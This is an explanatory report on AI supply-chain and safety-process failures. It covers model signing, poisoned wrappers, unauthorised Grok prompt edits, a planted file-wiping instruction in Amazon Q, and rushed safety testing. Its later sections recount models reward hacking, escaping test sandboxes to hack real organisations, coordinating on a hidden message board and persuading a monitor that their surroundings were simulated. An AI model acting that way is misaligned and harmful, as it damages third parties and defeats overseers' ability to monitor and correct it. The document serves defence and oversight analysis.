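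Pinned packages eventually need updating, so PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the past few days. In September 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) called this probably the best current defence. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, even on PyPI's longer estimate of how long they were available. It would have worked less well against the false torchtriton, which was available for about five days. People who want a nightly version also don't want to wait.

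Cooldowns also depend on someone else finding the malware during the wait. FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM attack because the malware caused problems on a computer where it was installed. If everyone waited three days, researchers who scan new packages would have to find the malware. A cooldown also delays security fixes unless the developer makes an exception. Willison also notes that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, which stops an attacker from adding a malicious file to a version that people already trust.

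### Signatures, build records and inventories

A hash is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy place. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can probably replace the hash printed beside it. Model signing avoids this problem by attaching a signature that shows who published the model. The developer's software computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

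The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes OpenSSF Model Signing, a common format for signing models. Developers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as an email account. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so developers can notice if someone else signs under their name.

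There seems to be no published figure for the share of models that are signed. Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier research that found signatures rare on Hugging Face. Since 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) points out that users still have to check signatures themselves when they download a model. Red Hat supplies a tool that checks signatures before a model starts, but only on servers that an administrator has marked for it.

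A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) observes that developers often sign the weights but not the chat template, which an attacker can then alter. Signing the whole bundle closes this gap. Quantization causes a different problem, summed up in the title of an October 2026 paper, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. It stores weights with less precision so that a model needs less memory, and the resulting file no longer matches the original signature. Whoever quantizes the model has to sign it again, and the user must then trust that person as well. Large models also take time to check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest exceed a terabyte. At one gigabyte a second, checking a one-terabyte file would take about 17 minutes.

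A build attestation is signed evidence of how a file was built. The best-known framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines increasingly strict levels of this evidence, and a related system, in-toto, signs a record of each step. PyPI offers a version of this through Trusted Publishers, which lets a project's approved build system upload releases with short-lived credentials.

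Trusted Publishers would have made the LiteLLM attack harder, because there would have been no permanent password to steal. FutureSearch claims it would have prevented the attack entirely, but the compromised scanner was running inside the build system, and in a shared environment it might still have been able to interfere with a release. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers and begun moving its security scans into a separate environment, which is just as important.

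An inventory, or bill of materials, lists the components of a system. CycloneDX, one standard format, has a version for AI models and datasets. On the afternoon of 24 March, a company with a complete inventory could have searched it for the two bad versions of LiteLLM instead of inspecting every server. Inventories are less useful for AI software with irregular version numbers, because tools that compare versions can make errors with them, as Yang and colleagues found. An inventory can also list a model's name and version correctly without revealing a backdoor in its weights, as Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* points out.

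### One altered weight

A toy example shows what a signature can detect. Suppose a model has four weights, 12, 7, 25 and 9. To compute its hash, start from zero, and for each weight multiply the running total by 31, add the weight, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

0 × 31 + 12 = 12
12 × 31 + 7 = 379
379 × 31 + 25 = 11,774, remainder 807
807 × 31 + 9 = 25,026, remainder 101

The developer signs the number 101 and publishes the model. An attacker then changes the third weight from 25 to 26 on the download site. The customer's software repeats the calculation:

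379 × 31 + 26 = 11,775, remainder 808
808 × 31 + 9 = 25,057, remainder 132

The signature is for 101, so verification fails. The attacker can't sign 132 without the developer's secret key. With this toy hash, he could still pass verification by also changing the last weight from 9 to −22, which brings the result back to 101. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

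Now suppose that poisoned training data had changed the third weight to 26 before the developer signed anything. The developer's software computes 132, and the developer signs it. Every customer also gets 132, so verification succeeds. The signature correctly shows that the developer published this file and that nobody has altered it since.

### Is ordinary software security enough?

The recorded attacks suggest that established software security practices would stop most attacks of this kind if people applied them. PyTorch could have prevented the attack on it by reserving a package name. A file format that can't contain code would have made the malicious models on Hugging Face harmless, and pinning Trivy to a safe version would probably have stopped the attack on LiteLLM at its first step. None of these measures requires AI research, and most are free.

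Cesarano and Monperrus are more pessimistic. If an attacker controls the computers on which a company trains a model, the company may sign a backdoored model and attach a valid record of how it was made. An outsider can't expose the fraud by training the model again, because retraining would give different weights even if nobody had cheated. They conclude that SLSA and in-toto replace trust in the file with trust in whoever vouches for it. Ranjan Pal, Alok Kumar Rai and Bodhibrata Nag, three business-school academics, made the same argument in Business Today in October 2026.

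According to LiteLLM, initial evidence suggested that the attackers bypassed its build system and uploaded the malicious files directly to PyPI. FutureSearch also found no matching release in the project's public code. This contradicts both articles, which use LiteLLM as an example of a compromised build system that produces malicious files with valid signatures. Checking where the files came from would have exposed them, so the case supports using such checks.

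Ordinary software also requires trust in the signer. A signed program can contain malicious code that its own developer wrote, and rebuilding it from the same source would reproduce that code exactly. Likewise, if training could be repeated exactly, a second run on poisoned data would learn the same backdoor. Somebody can find malicious code by reading a program's source, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. So being unable to read models seems a more serious obstacle than being unable to rebuild them.

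The record may also make ordinary security look more adequate than it is. Password-stealing malware has to contact the attacker and sometimes crashes the computer. A backdoored model doesn't need to do either until someone uses the trigger, so there could be undiscovered cases. The three incidents show that conventional attacks are common enough to deserve attention first, but they are poor evidence that poisoned weights are rare.

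Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much of the process outsiders must take on trust. Preparing data, converting files and quantizing a model can be made repeatable, so a second party could redo them and compare hashes. Only training would need other evidence, perhaps from secure hardware that signs a record of what ran on it. They concede that this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

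Pal, Rai and Nag propose concentrating on a few critical components. They describe an AI system with about 11,500 packages that looks for lung nodules in CT scans at 200 hospitals. In their analysis, every path from a supply-chain fault to a missed diagnosis runs through five components. One is the build system, which they consider at least as dangerous as the model because it can replace the model everywhere at once. Another is a settings file that determines how suspicious a scan must look before a radiologist sees it. Hardly anything depends on that file, so a count of dependencies would rank it near the bottom, yet changing one line could make the system miss cancers in every hospital.

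## System prompts and safety settings changed in live products, from 2025

A change to a system prompt or a filter's settings takes effect the next time the program reads the file, so an edited prompt affects the next user. Data poisoning and fine-tuning, by contrast, work only through training, and a malicious package does nothing until somebody installs it.

System prompts also tend to get less scrutiny than code. Programmers usually show new code to a colleague and run automatic tests on it before release. A system prompt is a page of English that looks harmless, and a company may keep it in an administration panel that its code review doesn't cover. Prompts are also hard to judge by reading, since the reviewer has to guess how the model will apply each sentence in future conversations.

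### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had this kind of trouble three times in 2025. Its chatbot Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, where other users can see the answers and complain about them.

In February, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He thought the system was "working as it should" because users could read xAI's prompts. This did let outsiders find the line, but one employee had still been able to change what a public chatbot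 said about the company's owner without a colleague's approval.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC's journalists got similar answers when they tried it themselves, so the behaviour is well documented, but the only account of its cause comes from xAI.

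In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing prompts without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The statement did not include the person's name, the altered text or an explanation of how the edit got past the review.

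Outsiders therefore can't tell whether somebody bypassed a technical lock or the review was just a rule that anyone with the right password could ignore. The February edit makes the second explanation more likely, but that is a guess. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the prompts xAI then published contained mainly technical instructions and no trace of political influence. They would look the same if xAI had already deleted the offending line, so they don't confirm or contradict the company's account. xAI could have published the deleted line too, with the time of each change. When Grok later questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the May edit was responsible.

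### The July fault

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI this time blamed its own update rather than an unauthorised edit. The update, made at about 11 p.m. the night before to code that feeds into Grok, accidentally brought back a set of old instructions.

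xAI's engineers ran experiments to find out which instructions caused the problem. They blamed three passages. One encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hatred, Grok followed this advice by joining in. The last two passages look like ordinary advice on style, and a hurried reviewer would probably have approved them.

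The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said that it noticed the bad responses that morning and began investigating immediately, so the faulty instructions stayed live for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. If they noticed only at noon, the round-the-clock monitoring promised in May had missed the problem for 13 hours, but if they noticed soon after midnight, they took almost 15 hours to stop it.

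xAI was also changing Grok's politics on purpose. On the same day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a similar instruction in the prompts xAI published after the fault, along with one that allowed politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. The Decoder blames the whole episode on Musk's efforts to build his own political views into the model. That is an interpretation, and it doesn't show that anyone restored the old instructions deliberately.

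Publishing prompts worked better for a separate problem that month. When people asked Grok 4, a new model, for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025) quoted the sentences xAI added to correct this and noticed when the company later added the words "even when asked" to one of them. Outsiders could see what xAI had changed in its published files, but not whether its servers used the same text.

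### A planted instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the programming tool Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an outsider planted an instruction in it without breaking into any customer's computer.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how an intruder got malicious code into a release of the extension. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, had given its automated build system a token (a kind of password for programs) with too many permissions. The intruder used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the build system then included it in version 1.84.0.

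SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) says the planted text instructed the assistant to return the computer to a near-factory state by deleting files and cloud resources, and to continue until it had finished. A person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had submitted code to the project on 13 July. AWS released the bad version on 17 July. By then or soon after, people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, counting all versions since its launch.

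AWS at first said that somebody had "attempted" a code change. In its bulletin, updated on 25 July, AWS acknowledges that the malicious code went out with the extension but says a syntax error kept it from running. The person who claimed responsibility said the code was defective on purpose, as a warning to Amazon. None of AWS's own safeguards had stopped the release, so if AWS is right about the error, customers were safe because of a flaw in the attack, deliberate or not.

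AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. A spokesperson said no customer resources were affected and called the underlying weakness "a known issue in two open source repositories", but did not say how long AWS had known about it.

The planted text would have caused damage through a legitimate tool that the customer had installed and trusted. A virus scanner that looks for known malicious programs could easily miss the text, because it was a paragraph of English. The assistant itself would then have issued the commands to delete files, using the user's permissions.

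### Approval prompts switched off for speed

Many coding assistants ask for the user's approval before running a command. This approval step might have protected Amazon Q's customers if the planted code had worked, but someone who can edit the assistant's software can also remove the step.

Users have their own reason to remove the approval step. If an assistant asks for approval 120 times a day and each answer takes ten seconds, the user loses 20 minutes and her concentration, almost always over harmless requests. After a week she may well choose "always allow", or approve everything without reading it, much as the Therac-25's operators pressed the key to proceed after every fault message. Approving without reading is arguably worse than choosing "always allow", because the log then makes it look as if a person checked each command.

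An assistant that asks for approval only before it deletes files, sends data elsewhere or uses a password would interrupt less often, and its users would have more reason to read each request. If the product allows it, an employer can also lock the setting so that an employee in a hurry can't switch approval off. The lock helps little if prompts are still so frequent that everyone clicks through them.

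### Stolen access to Microsoft's AI services

Someone with a customer's password can tamper with an AI service without planting anything in its software. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, which it calls Storm-2139, that collected login credentials customers had accidentally exposed in public. Its members used these to get into accounts for AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making forbidden content such as sexual images of celebrities.

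Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users. The announcement doesn't explain how the network altered the services, so it is unclear how much was tampering and how much was jailbreaking through a stolen account. Other companies may have been victims too. In a proposed amended complaint, Microsoft alleged that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys and a version of the software designed to work with Google's cloud.

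In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court and got an order that let it seize a website the network relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the network began to blame each other, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse the rest. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whom it did not name, and was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement. In October 2025, Tech Edition (2025) reported that Microsoft had referred the case.

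There is no public sign of a conviction. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a court listing that classes the suit as a trademark case, shows no final judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline with entries up to June 2026, mentions the seizure of the network's websites but no arrests. The same timeline reports prison sentences in Egypt in another Microsoft case, so the company would probably have mentioned any in this one. The lawsuit disrupted the business but did not secure the keys that other customers had left exposed.

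### Altered templates and settings files

Someone who repackages a model can hide a change in the files that come with it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, tests such an attack with two files. The first is a wrapper, a template or script that prepares the user's message for the model and formats the answer. The second contains metadata, the settings that the wrapper reads.

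*Conjunctive Poisoning* compares four arrangements. In one, both files, the wrapper and the metadata, are clean. In two others, only one file contains the condition that triggers the hidden change, and an inspector can find it there fairly easily. In the fourth, the wrapper contains an inconspicuous mark and the metadata contains a matching coded value. The wrapper changes the model's answer only if the two agree, so neither file looks suspicious alone. For ethical reasons, the researchers made only harmless changes, mostly adding a visible notice to the answer.

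They tried this with 15 language and image-reading models, and the hidden condition worked as designed every time. The table shows how often the altered answer still appeared in the main test, which covered five of the models.

| Defence | Altered answer still appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Inspecting the metadata | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| Screening prompts and answers | 68–76% |
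| Signing the model but not the two files | 75–82% |

In the last row, the signature covers neither file and shouldn't hinder the attack, yet the rate fell about as much as it did with a scanner. Some of the fall in every row may come from how the researchers formatted and measured the answers. A signature that covers both files blocks the attack completely.

Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the change, because the models' scores on six of seven standard tests moved by less than two percentage points. The exception was image captions, where the added notice itself lowered the score. The wrapper could also change a disclaimer or put words in bold every time, but it reordered recommendations in only 17% of cases, largely because many answers contained no list.

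The wrapper changes the answer after the model has finished, so testing 15 models adds less than it seems to. Any program that handles the answer could make the same change, whatever model produced it. The attack also needs a secret key that is in neither file and must already be on the victim's system. An outsider who only uploads a model would have difficulty putting the key there, so the method suits a contractor or employee who sets up the system.

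The researchers propose a check that compares the live wrapper with an approved hash before each use and blocks the wrapper if they don't match. It also records which wrapper handled the answer. The check ignores differences in spacing so harmless reformatting doesn't stop the service. It needs a trustworthy original, which open-source projects don't always provide. Whoever decides which differences to ignore can also make the check too strict or too lax.

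### Controlling changes

Version control, the standard way to manage code, stores every version of a file with the author and time of each change. It also works for prompts and filter settings, but only if the live system loads them from version control. If an engineer edits the text directly on the server, the history will not include that change.

Two-person approval has the same weakness, as somebody got around xAI's review process in May. Approval is effective only if the server rejects any prompt that a second person hasn't approved. AWS's build system released whatever was in the repository. If each release had required approval, a person could have stopped the change made with the stolen token before it reached customers, as long as the token couldn't be used to remove the requirement.

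The second person should look at the model's answers as well as the text. Suppose the May edit affected half of Grok's replies. The chance that five unrelated test questions would reveal it is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

A test of this kind costs almost nothing to run. It might have missed the July fault, which depended on what other people had written in a thread, so the test set should also include some hostile threads.

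Narrow credentials would have helped most with Amazon Q, because a token that could only read the repository could not have been used to add anything to it. Short-lived credentials are a better defense against Storm-2139, since a key that lasts an hour will usually have expired by the time a thief finds it on a public website. Microsoft (2025), in its annual report on digital threats, describes software that looks for keys nobody has used for months and recommends replacing or removing them.

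A hash check of live files would catch a direct edit on the server, but it might have missed xAI's July incident. Each prompt file could have matched its approved version while the code combined the files with instructions that should have been removed. To catch this, the check would have to cover the final text just before the model reads it, excluding the parts that differ for each user. As with poisoned weights, a hash check doesn't help when the official version is itself bad, though AWS later published the hash of version 1.84.0, which customers could use to find copies they still had.

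Security products can also warn a company when somebody changes a safeguard. Palo Alto Networks' *AI safeguards were modified* describes an alert for changes to AI filters on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Palo Alto Networks rates an ordinary change as "informational" and an unusual one as only "low" severity. These ratings make sense because most such changes are legitimate, and constant alarms would teach staff to ignore them. But a busy security team may never read an informational alert. A customer could make the alerts more useful by checking each one against the list of approved changes and treating any unapproved change as urgent.

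Text is easier to defend than weights in only one respect, rollback. Restoring the last good version needs no retraining and can take effect as quickly as the original edit. xAI would probably have shortened the July episode by restoring the previous day's code first and looking for the sentences responsible later. Rollback can't remove software that customers have already installed, so when AWS withdrew version 1.84.0, it had to ask customers to remove their own copies.

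### Executives who can overrule the review

All these controls depend on the company wanting to stop the change. When a journalist asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee behind the May edit, it replied that he would have no need to sneak around. A chatbot's answer isn't evidence of who made the edit, but the reasoning is sound. An owner can order an edit, have two employees approve it and release it through the proper channels. The edit will then pass the hash check and appear in the version history as an authorised change.

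Each control still limits an executive a little. Version control leaves a record, although he may be able to have it deleted. If he has no password for the live system, he needs an engineer to make the change, who then becomes a witness. The second approver could refuse, but that takes some courage if the executive can fire her. If alerts go only to his own staff, acting on them takes similar courage.

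Publishing the prompts makes it harder for him to get around them secretly. People will notice if he stops publishing them, and publishing one text while using another requires the cooperation of employees who might disclose it. He can still make an unpopular change openly, as xAI did with its instruction about media bias, but outsiders can then object and customers can leave.

A control binds him only if he can't remove it on his own. The second approver might answer to the board instead of to him, or an outside organisation might hold one of two keys that the server requires. If he owns most of the company and can replace the board, only the outside key still limits him, and he may be able to cancel the contract behind it too.

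Companies also have good reasons to let one person act alone. If a chatbot starts praising Hitler at night, an employee should be able to intervene without waiting for a second person's approval. Letting anyone tighten a safeguard but requiring two people to loosen it works for a filter with a numerical threshold, but not for a prompt, where an added restriction can do harm, as the February edit to Grok did by restricting which sources it could use. It would be safer to let one person acting alone only switch the service off or restore a version that two people had already approved.

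## Safety checks skipped or overrun at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

An AI company can weaken its own safeguards by setting a release date that leaves too little time for testing. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test new AI systems for safety before releasing them. A year later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

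One of the newspaper's anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests replied that a week was enough to complete them, but admitted the schedule had been squeezed. A spokesperson denied the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to do tests that had once taken months. Some testers of a new model, o3, had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, said they had been given six months, and that some dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

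Both reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, and neither shows that a shortened test let a particular harm through. OpenAI is also right that automation can shorten a test, since a computer can put thousands of fixed questions to a model in hours. It helps less when people are looking for abilities that nobody has thought to ask about. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each week of discovering a certain hidden fault. In 26 weeks they would find it with a probability of

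1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.94

The probability in one week is 10%. Quadrupling the number of testers would raise it to about 34% if they worked independently, still far below the six-month figure.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

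The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers studying flattery, but its release process did not test for it, so managers had to weigh good scores against the testers' vague unease. They relied on the scores and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

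OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline, so it is weak evidence of haste. But the testers' doubts gave the company a reason to wait, and it probably would have found the problem by taking a few days to turn them into a test. OpenAI has since promised that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when no score supports them.

### Training tasks made faster than Anthropic could check them

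Checks during training can also fall behind. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and a program scores the results. The task, its tools and the scoring program together form an environment. A faulty environment may encourage reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might rewrite the test that checks its code instead of fixing the code.

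By spring 2026, Anthropic was making environments faster than its systems could vet them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide about each one it flagged, and faults began to appear faster than staff could filter and fix them. For example, if a company built 120 environments a week and could check only 100, it would have 200 waiting after ten weeks. It would then have to delay training, find more reviewers or train on unchecked environments.

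In February, Mythos Preview, a Claude model then in training, started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in some training runs. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad intentions, but if training rewards or penalises it, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. A commentary by thezvi lists further lapses from the company's August risk report, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production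 run.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the environments' builders tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

Some faulty environments stayed in training at Anthropic longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. The company doesn't explain why. A long queue may have contributed, since a reviewer who has just cleared several false alarms tends to expect another. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help but will also slow each decision.

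To find out how much damage faulty training environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a scoring program. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

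This is good evidence that bad training tasks can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of what a few bad tasks do among many good ones, because the researchers had chosen all 80 for their faults. Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse incidents, but it has no version of its real training without them for comparison.

### Outside tests with the internet left on

Anthropic also measures how well its models can hack, to learn which safeguards they need. Outside companies build some of these tests. In one kind, the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models run without the filters that normally block hacking, so the test environment has to keep them away from real computers.

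After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs. In each incident, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the Israeli security company that built the tests.

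In the most serious incident, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic had reached two organisations by the time it published its report, and neither had noticed anything.

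Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate probably understates the danger, because the total includes runs whose environments may have been sealed properly. The rate also matters less than it seems to, because a single attempt to open a public website from inside the test would have shown that the connection was open, while waiting for a model to misbehave might take thousands of runs. Neither company made this check reliably, and neither monitored these runs as they happened. When Anthropic searched the records, it found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April.

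In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The January incident means that the fault, or one like it, lasted about six months.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by the same supplier, Irregular. In November 2026 Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressures, and said that the repair was straightforward and took less than a day. He has given few technical details, so it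 is impossible to tell which check was skipped under time pressure.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had received several warnings beforehand. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

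| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
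| 4–5 July | Agent activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, about six weeks after the first warning and two weeks after the second. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The June decision is the hardest to defend, because staff had already confirmed that the alert was real. They may have seen agents passing notes as an oddity in a test, since nobody yet knew where it would lead.

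OpenAI attributes the decision to poor communication and unclear rules about who should escalate a concern or stop a run, not to a deadline. The decision to resume testing in July has a similar explanation, since the security team had repaired the damaged service without understanding that agents were cooperating through it.

OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, where the models were running with reduced safeguards. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring it had in July might not have done as well, because OpenAI used the incident to improve its ability to recognise this behaviour.

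The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools didn't work. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI's reviewers would have had to catch this during training, weeks before any alarm about Hugging Face.

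### Security faults in AI-written code

Developers under time pressure also let AI models write their software, including the software that runs safeguards. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2022) tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in 89 programming situations where a security fault was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

Copilot has changed greatly since then, but later models still had the problem. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found security faults in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models were better at writing code that worked, but hardly better at writing secure code. Veracode sells tools that look for such faults. Both tests used tasks designed to invite faults, so neither percentage is the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe.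 Neither test compared the models with human programmers on the same tasks.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) compared 47 participants who programmed with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe it was secure. The study used an old assistant, and many participants were students. The false confidence is more worrying for a company in a hurry, because programmers who trust the code are less likely to ask a colleague to check it.

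An AI assistant also produces code faster than colleagues can read it, so code can queue for review as training environments did at Anthropic. Anthropic now uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. This keeps up with the volume, but an AI reviewer may overlook the faults that an AI programmer tends to make, just as two AI judges can miss the same cases. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether a person or a model wrote the messy code behind its leak.

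### Checking isolation before each run

Anthropic now asks every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the test environment has no route to the internet. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside another sealed environment. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. The evidence supports this, since the models used a connection that somebody had left open.

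The same check would not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its environment before the agents found unknown flaws in it. In autumn, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its strengthened defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents again found unknown flaws and misconfigurations that let them escape. OpenAI repaired these and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

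One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause of the flaw in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A company that had installed every available update could therefore still have had the flaw.

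Testers should also make sure that each task has a solution. The test that led to the breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A model given an impossible task can do little except give up or look for a way around it, and OpenAI's models rarely gave up. However, removing the unsolved tasks would have made the test less useful for measuring the most capable models, because a task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible.

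### Stopping a run automatically

Staff can't watch every run, so Anthropic and OpenAI have added software that intervenes. Anthropic's classifier blocks an action that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors page its researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

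OpenAI's new rule is an improvement because, when people are unsure, an evaluation now stops unless somebody can justify continuing, instead of continuing by default, as it did in June. Speed matters because the agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to The Next Web. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and staff who misjudged the June alert might have put it in a lower category.

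A monitor can also misjudge an agent's actions or be bypassed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the incident in which Claude published malicious software. Claude had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. In October, The Straits Times reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

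### Gates, extra staff and pauses

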